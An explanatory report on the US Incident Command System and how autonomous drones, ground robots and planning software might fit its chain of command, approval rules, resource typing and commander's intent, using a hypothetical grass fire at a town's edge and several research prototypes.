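# Autonomous agents under incident command: orders, limits, approval and accountability in emergency response

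## Incident command and the machines that now work under it

The Incident Command System (ICS) is the standard American hierarchy and set of procedures for managing an emergency. California fire agencies and the US Forest Service designed it in the 1970s for wildfires. Police, medical and public works agencies now use it too, for floods, chemical spills, plane crashes and planned events such as parades, and several other countries have copied or adapted it. Each ICS organisation is set up for one incident, draws its members from whichever agencies the incident needs, and dissolves when the work ends.

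The designers of incident command wrote its rules for people. Fire services have since begun to use autonomous agents at incidents, which are machines or programs that choose some of their own actions in pursuit of an assigned goal. They include drones that search for hot spots or drop foam, ground robots, and programs that forecast the fire or draft plans. Putting such an agent under a commander raises questions about who gives it orders, what it may do without approval, what happens when contact fails, and who is accountable for any harm it causes.

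### The fires of 1970 and the FIRESCOPE programme

Over 13 days in 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. The Laguna and Clampitt fires were the most notable, according to the US Department of Agriculture. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, a chronology of the programme that followed, records that all the agencies cooperated as well as they could, but that poor communication and coordination hampered them.

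The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists more exactly what went wrong in those years. Too many people reported to one supervisor. Agencies arrived with different organisational structures and different words for the same things, and their radios were incompatible. Information about the fire was missing or unreliable, agencies hardly planned together, and nobody could be sure who had authority. The Forest Service thinks the worst problem was probably that the objectives of the whole effort were unclear or unstated. Under those conditions crews tended to pick their own tasks without direction, which firefighters call freelancing.

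Congress responded in 1971 by funding Forest Service research. The next year the state forestry department, the governor's Office of Emergency Services, the Los Angeles city fire department and three county fire departments (Los Angeles, Ventura and Santa Barbara) joined the work. The joint programme was called FIRESCOPE, originally short for Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies. It produced ICS, which organises the response to a single incident, and the Multi-Agency Coordination System, which allocates crews and equipment when several incidents need the same ones at once.

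The Forest Service names four requirements that the designers settled on early:

- The system had to suit incidents of any kind and size.
- Agencies had to be able to use it for everyday calls as well as disasters.
- It had to be standard enough for strangers from distant agencies to fit into one structure quickly.
- It had to be cost effective.

The second requirement matters more than it may seem to, because people under pressure fall back on what they do every week.

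Adoption took about a decade. The partners agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and ran limited field tests. In 1978 they used parts of ICS on several wildfires, and the Los Angeles Fire Department formally adopted it. The state forestry department followed in 1980, and by 1981 the major fire agencies across Southern California were using it widely. FIRESCOPE's *Past, Current and Future Directions* (1988) says system design cost $5 million between 1972 and 1977, and that federal funding stopped in 1982 with about 60 percent of the planned system complete. The report also credits ICS with lower costs and fewer injuries in the 1988 fire season, but it gives no comparison figures, and FIRESCOPE was evaluating its own system.

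ICS became national doctrine after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A presidential directive, HSPD-5, called for a single national approach, and in 2004 the Department of Homeland Security issued the National Incident Management System (NIMS), which contains ICS. The current edition is the third, dated October 2017, according to *Major Components of NIMS* from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Federal agencies have little choice about following NIMS. For example, the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) cites a statute, HSPD-5 and the department's own manual as requiring the department to use and comply with it.

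### The positions, from the top down

The incident commander has overall authority over the response and responsibility for it. According to *IS-0200.c Basic Incident Command System for Initial Response*, a standard FEMA training course, that authority sometimes comes with the commander's ordinary job, as when a fire chief takes charge of a house fire. Otherwise an elected official or agency head delegates it, preferably in writing, with legal and financial limits. The official who delegates authority keeps ultimate responsibility for the incident. An agency may appoint a lower-ranking person as commander if that person is better qualified.

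Three officers form the command staff and report directly to the commander. The public information officer deals with the press and the public. The liaison officer is the contact for outside agencies. The safety officer watches for hazards and has the authority to stop an unsafe act anywhere at the incident.

Below them the work divides into four sections. Operations directs all tactical work, from hose lines to aircraft, and usually has the most people. Planning tracks resources, maps the situation, prepares the plan for the next period and includes technical specialists, such as experts on fire behaviour. Logistics supplies radios, food, fuel and medical care for the responders. Finance and administration records hours, contracts, claims and costs. The commander performs any function that nobody else has taken on, so at a car fire one officer may do all of these jobs.

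As an incident grows, the operations section adds layers, each with a fixed title for the person in charge.

| Level | Person in charge | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Director | Several divisions or groups, once there are too many for the section chief |
| Division | Supervisor | All work within one geographic area |
| Group | Supervisor | One function, such as search, wherever it takes place |
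| Strike team | Leader | A set number of resources of the same kind and type |
| Task force | Leader | Mixed resources with common communications |
| Single resource | Boss | One crew, or one piece of equipment with the people who run it |

On a small incident, aircraft report to the operations section chief or directly to the commander. On a larger one, the commander may set up an air operations branch, whose director can form an air tactical group to coordinate aircraft in flight and an air support group to handle work on the ground. The question of where a drone crew fits among these positions is newer. One sign of the difficulty is that the definition in the table's last row includes both the equipment and its people.

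Few incidents need the whole structure. FEMA estimates that about 95 percent are small, with a commander and a few single resources. It grades incidents from Type 5, such as a vehicle fire with up to six responders, to Type 1, which usually involves more than 1,000 people and lasts several operational periods.

### The rules that hold it together

The chain of command is the line of authority from the incident commander down to each crew or machine. Unity of command means that each person on that line takes orders from only one supervisor. This rule addresses two of the failures of the early 1970s, unclear authority and conflicting instructions. Under FEMA's rules, work assignments, resource requests and progress reports must go through the chain of command, but any two people on the incident may share other information freely. A planner may tell a crew leader that the wind is shifting, but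 may not tell the crew to move. A program that sends messages to many people at once will need a careful distinction between giving information and assigning work.

Under unified command, several agencies share the commander's role and work to one plan, typically because the incident crosses a boundary or no single agency has enough authority or resources to manage it alone. The agencies' commanders sit at one command post and agree on a single set of objectives. Each responder still has only one supervisor, which is a separate principle called unity of command.

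Span of control is the number of subordinates that one supervisor directs. FEMA's guideline is five, with three to seven as the usual range, and supervisors may depart from it depending on the task, the hazards and the distances. When a supervisor has too many subordinates, the remedy is to add another layer of supervision. The guideline concerns people who can look after themselves for a while. Researchers have directly tested how far it applies to drones by studying how many machines one person can supervise.

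Management by objectives means that the commander states what the response must achieve and lets the levels below work out how. FEMA illustrates the difference between objectives, strategies and tactics with a crashed tractor-trailer leaking into a river. The objective is to stop the spread by 6 p.m. that day, the strategy is to use barriers, and the tactic is to build one from absorbent material on the downhill side of the crash. The commander sets the objective and strategy, and the operations section, once it exists, chooses the tactic. Objectives must be measurable, attainable and within the commander's authority. They follow three priorities, in order: life safety, stabilising the incident, and preserving property.

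The incident action plan sets out the objectives, assignments and safety rules for one operational period, usually 12 or 24 hours. At a minimum, it states what must be done, who does it, how people communicate, and what to do if someone gets hurt. Small incidents often run on a spoken plan. On large ones, the staff hold a fixed series of meetings each period, first on objectives, then on tactics, then on the whole plan. The commander then approves the document, and supervisors brief their people from it. A good briefing gives the task, its purpose and the end state. The purpose and end state make up the commander's intent, a short statement that lets subordinates adapt when the plan no longer fits.

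Arriving crews and equipment register with the incident at check-in, so that the planning section knows what is there and can track it until it leaves. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* adds that resources should deploy only when the proper authority has requested and dispatched them, because uninvited help burdens the commander and is hard to track. FEMA lists check-in under "accountability", along with resource tracking, span of control and personal responsibility. This use of the word is narrower than the everyday sense of having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. FEMA's sample letter of delegation uses the everyday sense when it names the official to whom the commander is accountable.

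Command often changes hands because a shift ends or the incident outgrows the first officer on scene. The transfer requires briefing the incoming commander on everything essential to safe operations and notifying all incident personnel. A standard form, ICS 201, records the map, objectives, current actions and resource status. The outgoing commander remains in charge until the transfer takes place.

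### Other countries

Australia built its own version, the Australasian Inter-service Incident Management System (AIIMS), after the Ash Wednesday bushfires of 1983. The latest edition is the *AIIMS manual 2025 eBook* (2025) from AFAC, the council of Australian and New Zealand fire and emergency services. It replaced the 2017 edition in October 2025 and kept its core principles and functional sections. AFAC's *Course in Awareness of AIIMS* uses the title Incident Controller for the person in charge, which reflects a different idea of the role. Australian and New Zealand doctrine treats command as authority within one agency and control as authority to assign tasks across agencies. Under New Zealand's Coordinated Incident Management System, a controller can thus give the police a task while police commanders direct the officers who carry it out. The United Kingdom keeps services further apart.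 A British fire service has an incident commander with sector commanders below, much like the American pattern, but at a major incident the police, fire and ambulance services each keep their own commanders, who meet at one place and coordinate. An American operations chief under unified command could therefore send a police drone over a fire as part of the common plan, whereas a British fire commander would have to ask the police commander for it.

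### Four kinds of machine

Scouting drones are the most established of these machines. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that US federal agencies use drones to map fires, find hot spots and ignite planned burns. On August 30, 2026, uncrewed aircraft specialists launched one to look for hot spots on the Timber Fire in Los Padres National Forest, near Big Sur in California. Such drones commonly carry thermal cameras, which generally see through smoke better than ordinary cameras do. The map a commander receives from a drone is still an interpretation, and is fairly prone to error. *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures* (Baydemir, 2026), a review of the engineering literature on wildfires, reports that drones can mistake other hot surfaces for fire. They can also miss an object because of "thermal crossover",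 when it reaches the same temperature as its background and the contrast between them disappears. The review also warns that laboratory tests and controlled burns have limited realism.

Suppression aircraft act directly on the fire. For decades these have been helicopters and air tankers with pilots aboard, but they now include large drones that drop water, retardant or foam. According to Zander (2026), in *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones*, Aspen, Colorado is the first place to try one new generation of these drones. Fire crews there are training to pilot foam-carrying drones made by Seneca, with AI assisting the foam delivery. Nobody yet knows how effective they are. TechSpot's *Fire departments are testing autonomous drones that fight wildfires* (2026) describes a California company's demonstrations of autonomous drones that work under firefighters' direction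 and are intended to attack a fire before crews arrive. This is hard to reconcile with ICS, because FEMA requires the first responder on scene to take command and size up the situation. A drone cannot do that, so somebody at a distance would have to hold command from launch.

Ground robots are less advanced than drones for wildfire work. They could carry equipment or sensors into places too hot or unstable for people, but steep slopes, loose rock and fallen timber stop machines that work well on pavement. Hossain describes researchers who are still testing robots on rough terrain. A commander in 2026 is much more likely to have a drone than a ground robot.

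The fourth kind is the software agent, which has no body. It runs on a computer at the command post or in a data centre, and it acts by producing forecasts, recommendations, draft plans or messages. Hossain reports that researchers are testing AI for forecasting fire and smoke behaviour. A forecasting model that runs only when a person starts it is a tool. It becomes part of an agent when the program selects which data to fetch, reruns the forecast as the wind changes and proposes moving a crew based on the result.

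Baydemir's distinction between connecting components and integrating their decisions applies to all four. A sensor can feed data to a drone, and the drone can feed data to a map, even if no one has decided which reading to use when two conflict or who may order a drop based on it. Engineers can connect the components, but those decisions belong to command, starting with how much each machine may do before a person approves.

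### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers describe that division of labour with two phrases. A human is "in the loop" when the machine acts only after a person approves. For example, a drone might detect a flare-up, compute and display a drop point, then hover until someone presses a button. A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The same drone would then fly to the flare-up and release its foam unless someone intervened.

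With a human in the loop, the response can be no faster than the approver, and a drone may drain its battery waiting for someone who is busy on the radio. With a human on the loop, the stop button helps only if the person notices the problem, decides to act and gets the command through before the drone does something irreversible. There is plenty of time for that during a ten-minute search pattern, but almost none when a drone is two seconds from dropping a heavy load above a crew. If the radio link has failed, the stop button does not work.

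The phrases fit individual actions better than whole machines. A drone may choose its own search path with a human on the loop but still need approval for each drop. A planning program may revise its forecast every ten minutes unprompted but need a person to approve any message to a crew. In remote piloting, the pilot makes the moves, so there is little for anyone to approve. Vendors and journalists often call all of these systems "autonomous", so it is useful to ask which actions a system takes alone and how long a person has to stop each one.

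### A fire at a town's edge

Suppose a fire starts at 2 p.m. in dry grass and brush on a slope west of a small town. The wind is pushing it downhill towards the last street of houses. A chief from the town's fire department arrives with the first engine and takes command. By 3 p.m. the chief has appointed a safety officer and the chiefs of the operations and planning sections. One division protects the houses, and another works the northern flank of the fire. The objectives are to get every resident of the last street out by 4:30 p.m. and to hold the fire west of that street until 8 p.m.

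An air operations branch coordinates a crewed helicopter dropping water and five county drones, which one operator runs as a team. Three drones carry thermal cameras and choose their own paths inside a block of airspace the branch has assigned them, with the operator on the loop. The other two carry foam. They can find a target and line up on it on their own, but the operator must approve each drop.

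The planning section at the command post uses a software agent that reads the drones' maps, the weather feed and crew positions, forecasts where the fire will be in an hour, and drafts assignments for the next operational period. The agent may send information to anyone on the incident, but it has no authority to give orders. The planning section chief reads its drafts before the commander sees them.

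So far the fire is burning only on town land, half a mile south of the national forest, and it has a single incident commander.

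## Where an autonomous system sits in the chain of command

In American wildfire practice, a drone is equipment that belongs to a crew, like a fire engine. People hold every position in the chain of command, from the pilot up to the incident commander. FEMA's *03OE-07-SUAS*, an entry in the agency's list of authorised equipment, describes a small drone as the aircraft and the gear needed to operate it. FEMA's *National Incident Management System Guideline for Resource Management Preparedness* (2021) divides resources into personnel, equipment, teams, supplies and facilities. It has no separate category for a machine that chooses some of its own actions, so an autonomous drone is sent to a fire as equipment or as part of a team.

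### The drone crew

The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) writes common standards for American federal, state, tribal and local fire agencies. *Standards for Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* (NWCG, 2024) lets each agency decide whether to adopt its standards. NWCG calls a drone crew a module and has four positions for the people who run one.

| Position | Work | Possible supervisors |
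|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Plans and flies missions, and keeps clear of other aircraft | Manager, module leader, air operations branch director or another assigned supervisor |
| Data specialist | Turns the drone's images and video into maps and other products | Manager, module leader, air operations branch director or incident commander |
| Manager | Supervises one crew and organises its missions | Module leader, air operations branch director, incident commander or another assigned supervisor |
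| Module leader | Oversees several crews and matches them to missions | Air operations branch director, operations section chief or incident commander |

NWCG's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Manager* calls the manager the "conduit" between the unmanned aircraft module and incident management. If the operations section chief wants to know whether the fire has crossed a road, the manager arranges a launch site, a schedule and a pilot for a flight to find out. Under the position standard for managers (NWCG, 2025), the manager confirms before the flight that the aircraft and pilots hold current approval cards for the work, and after it passes the data to the planning section chief.

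The manager's place in the chain varies from fire to fire. The same standard lists seven possible supervisors for the manager, including a division supervisor on the fire line and the incident commander. A drone crew therefore has to find out on arrival whom it works for. The National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) includes the chain of command among the things to settle at check-in in its checklist for data specialists.

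According to the NWCG (2025) position standard, the data specialist's first job is to find out which decision the flight should inform. The request may come from the situation unit leader in the planning section, while the specialist reports to the drone manager. This does not break unity of command as long as someone in the specialist's own chain assigns the work.

On a fire with several drone crews, the module leader picks the crew whose aircraft and sensors suit each mission. NWCG (2025) also makes the module leader responsible for coordinating "unassigned" drones, which operate at the fire without an assignment from the incident. The module leader checks their scope of work, hours and area of operation.

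A radio call to a drone goes to its pilot, and the call sign stays with the crew when the aircraft changes. For example, Unmanned R41 describes an aircraft (rotor-wing, Type 4, number 1), but under NWCG's rules a pilot who swaps that drone for a Type 3 keeps the original call sign.

### From the drones to the commander

In the fire at the town's edge, suppose that the county sent a manager along with the drone operator, who holds the pilot's position. The reporting line is then:

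five drones → operator → drone manager → air operations branch director → operations section chief → incident commander

The first link in the chain joins the operator to the drones, while every other link joins two people, who can brief each other, ask questions and object. The operator reports to the manager on whatever the drones do. The planning section's software agent is outside this chain, so the operator's own supervisor has to assign any new search area.

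A drone pilot answers to one authority for the mission and another for the flight. NWCG requires the pilot to get approval from the incident commander or a designee for the mission, such as finding out whether the fire has reached the last street. The pilot must also get clearance for the flight from the aerial supervisor, who coordinates the aircraft over the fire. In one of NWCG's sample radio calls, a pilot asks to work at 6,500 feet and below in Division A. The aerial supervisor, who is at 8,500 feet, agrees and asks the pilot to report when the mission is complete. This clearance covers where and how high the drone may fly, not what it is looking for. If no aerial supervisor is present, the pilots of the drone and the crewed aircraft keep their aircraft apart, and the drone gives way. These rules come from the 2024 edition, and NWCG (2025) has since announced an update.

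The pilot has separate legal authority over the aircraft and can decline a flight that looks too hazardous. The operations section chief may therefore not get a drone over the houses, even with good reason to want one.

Aerial ignition divides responsibility in the same way. Crews sometimes burn vegetation deliberately, and a drone can light the fire by dropping small incendiary spheres. Before the mission, the pilot agrees on the pattern with the firing boss, who supervises the burn. The boss then stands beside the pilot and decides where the spheres should fall, pointing to the places on the pilot's screen, while the pilot controls the aircraft.

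An autonomous drone can take over both flight decisions, such as choosing a route around a column of smoke, and mission decisions. Choosing which of two burning sheds gets the foam is a mission decision because it determines what the crew saves. Some choices are harder to classify, such as which end of a street to search first. In the example, the operator still approves each foam drop. If the drone chose its target and dropped the foam without asking, a supervisor could not point to a different place on the screen beforehand.

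### Four places a machine could take

Under ICS, anyone who joins an incident must be qualified for the job, check in, and have a named supervisor and a defined assignment. How well a machine can meet these requirements depends on whether it is used as a tool, a crew member, a supervisor of other machines or a staff adviser.

A tool meets the requirements for an assignment through its crew. Its owners have the aircraft inspected and carded, the pilot holds the qualification, and the crew checks in and holds the assignment. This works whether the drone picks its own route or a pilot steers it, because in both cases the commander knows whom to call. It fails when no crew holds the assignment, which could happen if a drone reaches the fire before any firefighter does.

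Crew membership is much harder, because NWCG wrote its qualifications for people. According to NWCG's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Pilot*, drone pilots have needed a firefighting course, an annual safety refresher and satisfactory service as a firefighter since January 2026. In a November 2025 memo, NWCG proposed requiring managers to have crew boss training and experience as a squad boss. A program cannot have served on a fire crew. The experience requirement has a practical basis, because NWCG found that in aerial ignition, pilots who already understood fire behaviour were better able to build a plan and adjust it during the mission. An agency could test a machine for that ability directly instead of requiring experience.

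NWCG also expects pilots to fly according to the incident's objectives and the leader's intent, comply with airspace instructions, and tell their supervisor when conditions change. A machine can follow an altitude limit, but it is much less clear how an evaluator would establish that the machine had understood a leader's intent well enough to depart from the plan.

Software comes closest to filling the data specialist's position. NWCG ranks the specialist as a "Follower", one leadership level below the other three positions. Much of the work is joining images into maps, marking features on them and cutting video, and a program could do most of that. But the specialist must also take responsibility for their own actions and decisions, and explain the limits of the sensors to the planning and operations staff. It makes sense for a person to keep the position and use a program for the mapping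 and video work.

A machine that supervises other machines need not change the chain of command. Suppose a coordinating program runs the three camera drones, dividing the search area among them and recalling any drone whose battery is low. This resembles the module leader's job of matching crews to missions, but the commander still treats the drones, the program and the operator as one resource with one boss. Using several drones together can speed up the work. NWCG reports that crews have done so on burns of more than 1,000 acres, which shortens the ignition and reduces pilot fatigue. A firing boss directs that work.

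If the program redirects another agency's drone, or tells a firefighter outside its crew to clear a landing spot, it is assigning work to resources that already have supervisors, and it would need a supervisory position of its own. NWCG expects a module leader to convey intent, make sure subordinates know who is in charge, deal with personnel problems and take action in the absence of orders. Assigning search areas is a small part of that job. A workable rule would let a machine direct other machines only within one crew, and only while a person in that crew can take back control of any of them. When the operator takes over a drone, the program must stop sending it instructions so that the drone doesn't have two supervisors.

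A staff adviser gives no orders, so this is the easiest role for a machine to fill after that of a tool. The town's planning software already has a defined assignment and a named supervisor, the planning section chief. Check-in could mean recording which version is running and who maintains it. Qualification is the hardest requirement to meet, because a commander can ask a human fire behaviour specialist which fires they have worked on and how their forecasts turned out, and the software would need a comparable record.

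### Teammate or equipment

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether people should regard autonomous systems as teammates. Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set out what that would take in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004). In their view, people working alongside a machine need to be able to predict and redirect it, and the machine should make its status and intentions plain and help coordinate the joint work. A tool that does its own task well can still disrupt everyone around it. They did not expect machines to make the full commitments that human teammates make to each other.

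Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, takes the opposite side in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He argues that the word "teammate" misleads designers into imitating people, when computers are useful largely because they differ from people. He wants designers to build powerful tools that keep users in control and leave responsibility with humans. On this view, a drone that can search a hillside in the dark is a very useful tool, and calling it a colleague only confuses people about who is responsible.

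In firefighting trials in Zurich, the drone's rank was unclear. This confusion matters in practice because firefighters expect a teammate to warn them of dangers such as a falling tree, and a drone mapping hot spots will not do that unless somebody has designed it to. Calling the drone "equipment" is also risky, because crews may then not think to tell its operator that they have moved.

Much of this disagreement goes away if an agency separates how the machine behaves from how it is listed on the organisation chart. Ground crews told NWCG that drones were so small and quiet that they struggled to keep track of where one was. In response, NWCG called for the firing boss to announce the drone's actions more actively. A drone could broadcast its own position and next move, as Klein and Woods would want, and still be listed as equipment. For now that looks like the better arrangement, because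 positions in ICS come with duties to explain oneself and accept correction. It depends on the operator being able to follow what the machine is doing, since otherwise the supervisor listed on the chart cannot really supervise it.

### Ordering an autonomous system by type

A commander who needs another aircraft usually asks for it by type. Resource typing gives standard descriptions of what a crew, aircraft or other resource can do, so a chief who requests a Type 2 helicopter from a distant agency knows roughly what will arrive. Type 1 is the most capable. Under FEMA's rules, a resource must meet every minimum for its type, so a team that meets all the Type 2 requirements except one is a Type 3.

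NWCG's *Aircraft, PMS 200* classifies air tankers by how much they carry. A Type 4 tanker carries up to 799 gallons and a Type 1 carries 3,000 to 5,999. It classifies drones by endurance, altitude, range and sensors. A Type 1 fixed-wing drone flies for 6 to 14 hours with a range of up to 50 miles, while a Type 4 rotorcraft flies for up to 20 minutes with a range of less than two miles. The drone table has no column for autonomy, water or foam, and NWCG acknowledges that some specialised aircraft do not fit it. HeliOps' *Beyond the Horizon* reports that more such aircraft are coming, as several companies are developing large water-dropping drones and US agencies are planning how to include them at fires.

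The county's foam drones would therefore need their own definition. Where no national definition exists, FEMA allows an agency to write one and asks it to share the result with FEMA and with partners who might borrow the resource. A useful definition for an autonomous drone would list the actions it takes without approval and how long a person has to stop each one. It would also cover what the drone does when the radio link fails, how many drones one operator can run, and the smoke, wind and terrain in which its makers or users have tested it. FEMA types equipment by size, power and capacity, and people and teams by experience and qualifications, so the definition of an autonomous drone needs criteria from both lists.

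FEMA's resource typing sets minimum capabilities and lets owners exceed them. That is harmless when the extra is range or battery life, but extra autonomy could do harm if a chief orders a drone that waits for approval before each drop and receives one that does not. The type definition would therefore also need a maximum level of autonomy. An agency could enter that maximum in FEMA's suggested inventory record, which has a field for limitations on a resource's use.

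Software also changes faster than hardware. A tanker will hold the same amount next month, but an update can change overnight how a drone selects its targets. NWCG includes software updates in the manager's equipment checks, so the manager could also compare the installed version with the one the agency typed. In the meantime, NWCG advises anyone who needs to know what a particular drone can do to ask its pilot, its manager or a drone coordinator. The town's chief would do well to ask the county operator, before the first launch, what the foam drones do on their own.

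## How an order becomes machine action

An incident commander's objective passes through several people before a drone acts on it, and the last of them must turn it into instructions that software can carry out. At each step, someone adds detail that the next person needs but usually also leaves something out, often the reason for the task or a limit that seemed too obvious to mention.

### From the objective to the flight

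One objective in the action plan for the fire at the town's edge is to get every resident of the last street out by 4:30 p.m. Suppose that at 3:10 p.m. the operations section chief sends engine crews to knock on doors and asks the air operations branch to look for anyone the crews might miss, in the gardens or on the slope behind the houses.

The branch director turns the request into an assignment for the drone crew to search the strip between the back fences and the fire from 3:20 to 4:15, staying below 200 feet because the helicopter is working above that. The assignment adds a place, a period and an altitude limit, but leaves out the 4:30 deadline. The drone manager picks the three camera drones and asks the operator to report anyone the drones find. The operator then enters a goal in the control software.

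| Field | Value | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Search for people | Operations section chief |
| Area | A four-sided shape on the map | The branch director named the strip, and the operator drew it |
| Altitude | 100 to 180 feet above the ground | The branch director set the ceiling, and the operator added a margin and a floor |
| Time | 3:20 to 4:15 p.m. | Branch director |
| Aircraft | Three camera drones | Drone manager |
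| Target | A warm object the size of a person | Operator, from the software's menu |
| If found | Hover and alert the operator | The manager asked for reports, and the operator chose hovering |
| At the end | Return to the launch site | Software default |

From this goal the software works out a route for each drone, and the autopilots turn the routes into changes of heading and motor speed. By this stage, the system represents the slope behind the houses as a four-cornered shape and a resident as a warm object of a certain size. The drones won't find someone sheltering in a metal shed and will ignore someone walking uphill just outside the shape, so they can complete their routes and return on time while a resident is still on the slope.

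Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiUAV-Plat*, built a simulator for testing drone-control software in which a command can be accepted but the task left undone, for example because the drone stopped too far from its target or covered only part of an area. Instructions can also omit the sequence in which tasks must be done. Wood, Nagarajan and colleagues (2016), in *Using Model-Based Simulation for Augmenting Incident Command System for Disaster Response*, imagine a plane crash at a chemical plant, where nobody should destroy the wreckage before specialists have taken samples from it. A robot told only to clear the wreckage could destroy it before the samples are taken.

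Engineers increasingly use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can write text or code, to do the operator's work of translating orders into machine instructions. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes models that can turn "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints without special training. One system, TypeFly, restricts the model to a small drone language with commands such as move and rotate. It produces a program in under half a second, about a tenth of the time needed to produce unrestricted code. A person also has fewer kinds of instruction to check when the language is small.

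Designers differ on what the model should do when an order leaves out information. In *From Intent to Infrastructure* (2026), a model sorts a request for a drone formation into objectives, constraints, surroundings and priorities. The sample request asks the drones to detect vehicles and carry video for rescuers but doesn't state which job comes first, so the model has to infer it. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which concerns spacecraft, is more cautious. Its model fills in only what the command explicitly supports and leaves the other fields blank for later planning. Blank fields would be useful at a fire because the software could ask the operator about them.

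### Commander's intent

Human crews cope with incomplete orders partly because they know the commander's intent, the purpose and end state behind the task. NWCG's *Leader's Intent* explains that senior people can't always absorb new information and redirect everyone in time, so those closest to the work have to adapt the plan themselves. Knowing the intent lets them keep doing this when the chain of command can't communicate.

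Leaders narrow intent as they pass it down the chain of command. According to *Refining Leader's Intent throughout the Chain of Command* (2021), from WFLDP, the American wildland fire leadership programme, a division leader concentrates on the incident objectives that affect the division, and a crew leader narrows these to tactical objectives. Each leader restates the task, purpose and end state for the people below. In the programme's exercise *Leader's Intent/Squid Fire* (2023), players must make sure that the resources assigned to them understand the intent.

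A 1993 US Army manual quoted in Colorado Firecamp's *Commander's Intent* required subordinates two levels below a commander to understand that commander's intent. In the example, the air operations branch director is two levels below the incident commander. The drone operator is four levels below and the drones are five, so the director and the manager both have to pass the purpose on. Colorado Firecamp also criticises the manual for reducing intent to a form of words. The German practice behind the idea depended on trust, shared expectations and close personal knowledge of subordinates. A firefighter looking for residents would check the shed and mention a blocked road without being told to, whereas a drone does these things only if its designers or operator have set it up to do them.

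Language models may narrow that difference. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), which is about military systems, describes agents that can combine a commander's transcribed intent with sensor data and set their own sub-goals. Older planning software needed people to list the possible goals in advance. The newer ability makes intent usable by a machine, but it also leaves the machine to decide what the intent requires. An operator can keep some control over that decision by stating four things explicitly:

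- The purpose of the search is to find anyone who still has to leave by 4:30, so covering the whole shape is only a means to that.
- A living person takes priority over a complete map.
- The drones must stay inside their airspace and below 200 feet, even if leaving it would serve the purpose.
- They must report back if they find a person, see a blocked road or can't finish by 4:15.

Suppose a camera drone detects someone just outside the search area. That person is relevant to the order's purpose, but the airspace limit stops the drone from following, and the reporting condition requires it to alert the operator at once. Software can also enforce some limits by blocking any task that would break them.

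### Intent among several agencies

Intent is harder to share between people who work for different organisations. In *Leading Cats*, Calderon, Hinds and Johnson (2013) studied this problem through past disasters. They use "command by intent" to mean an order that states the desired result and leaves the method open. They argue that such orders work only if agencies understand each other's goals and "house rules", meaning how each organisation expects its people to carry out an instruction.

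During the response to Hurricane Katrina, two marine sergeants borrowed a boat and got permission to help the Red Cross rescue people stranded in hospitals. On the way they saw people in attics and on rooftops and rescued them instead. Calderon and colleagues count this as a success because the sergeants served the overall aim of saving lives. Their choice is harder to judge from the hospitals' side, since patients may have been counting on that boat. A machine with the same freedom to depart from its orders should at least have to report the change.

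In another case, police stopped a man who was using his own canoe to rescue neighbours, because they took him for a looter. Their intent to keep order got in the way of the wider intent to save lives. Elsewhere, a federal agency cut a parish's emergency communication line, and the parish reconnected it and posted armed guards. After the 2001 attack on the Pentagon, by contrast, the assistant fire chief in command put federal staff beside him in the command post, so he knew where they were and could use their expertise.

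The researchers chose these retrospective cases because they were clear successes or failures, and they describe part of their explanation as an untested thesis. Still, the cases suggest agreeing on what an order means, including when to report, before lending a drone to another agency. For example, a county crew may take "search the street" to mean one pass and a report at the end, while the fire department expects a call as soon as anyone appears.

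*Information extraction in emergency management missions* (Calderon and Johnson, 2017) defines a command format that both people and machines can read. Every command has a period, a starting state, an end state, an intent and any house rules that apply. The sender may also specify a method or require a particular response. In an example based on a Katrina evacuation, a command allows 300 minutes to send a machine into a flooded basement and find out whether the building is likely to collapse within a week. A house rule requires that machine to report to a second machine, which decides.

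The example also shows that a structured order can easily omit its purpose. The intent field specifies which machine to send and what question to answer, but the mission record gives the reason, the evacuation of hundreds of people, elsewhere. The format's location fields record where a command comes from, so a drone would still need a search area and an altitude.

Calderon and Johnson tested the prototype in a month-long trial with eight people and in a simulated disaster with 12 people playing commanders. Users in the trial rarely created commands. Those playing commanders were about as willing to accept information from machines as from humans. Neither test measured whether a machine carried out a command correctly.

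### The NAMUR design

NAMUR is a Danish research project on using language models to help emergency teams direct several drones. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a prototype in which five software agents share the work of translating an order. The operator in the example might say, "Search the slope behind the last street, tell me if you find anyone, and bring the drones home at 4:15."

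The coordinator agent receives the command, infers what the operator wants and splits the command into subtasks for the other agents. The events agent handles delayed or repeated actions, in this case the return at 4:15. The spatial agent works out where "the slope behind the last street" is. It has a digital map with the live positions of the drones and any first responders the system tracks, and it can call other software to calculate distances and directions.

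The swarm agent chooses suitable drones and prepares their movements. The operator sees a preview of each request and must confirm it before the drones move. An execution tool then sends the drone identifiers and actions to the planning and flight-control software. Afterward, the summarizer agent writes a short summary of what the system did and its current state.

Fixed software tools compute the coordinates and flight paths, and they always give the same output for the same input. For search and rescue, these tools include a planner that covers an area while following the applicable rules. The language model chooses which tool to use and what inputs to give it, but doesn't generate the path itself. If the drones go to the wrong slope, an engineer can check whether the model chose the wrong place or the tool miscalculated the route.

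The preview lets the operator object before anything moves, much as a firing boss can point to a different spot on a pilot's screen. It should help the operator notice a wrong drone or street, but it is probably less helpful for catching a missing purpose or a forgotten limit, because neither appears as a line on a map. Confirming every movement also takes attention, which matters more as the number of drones grows.

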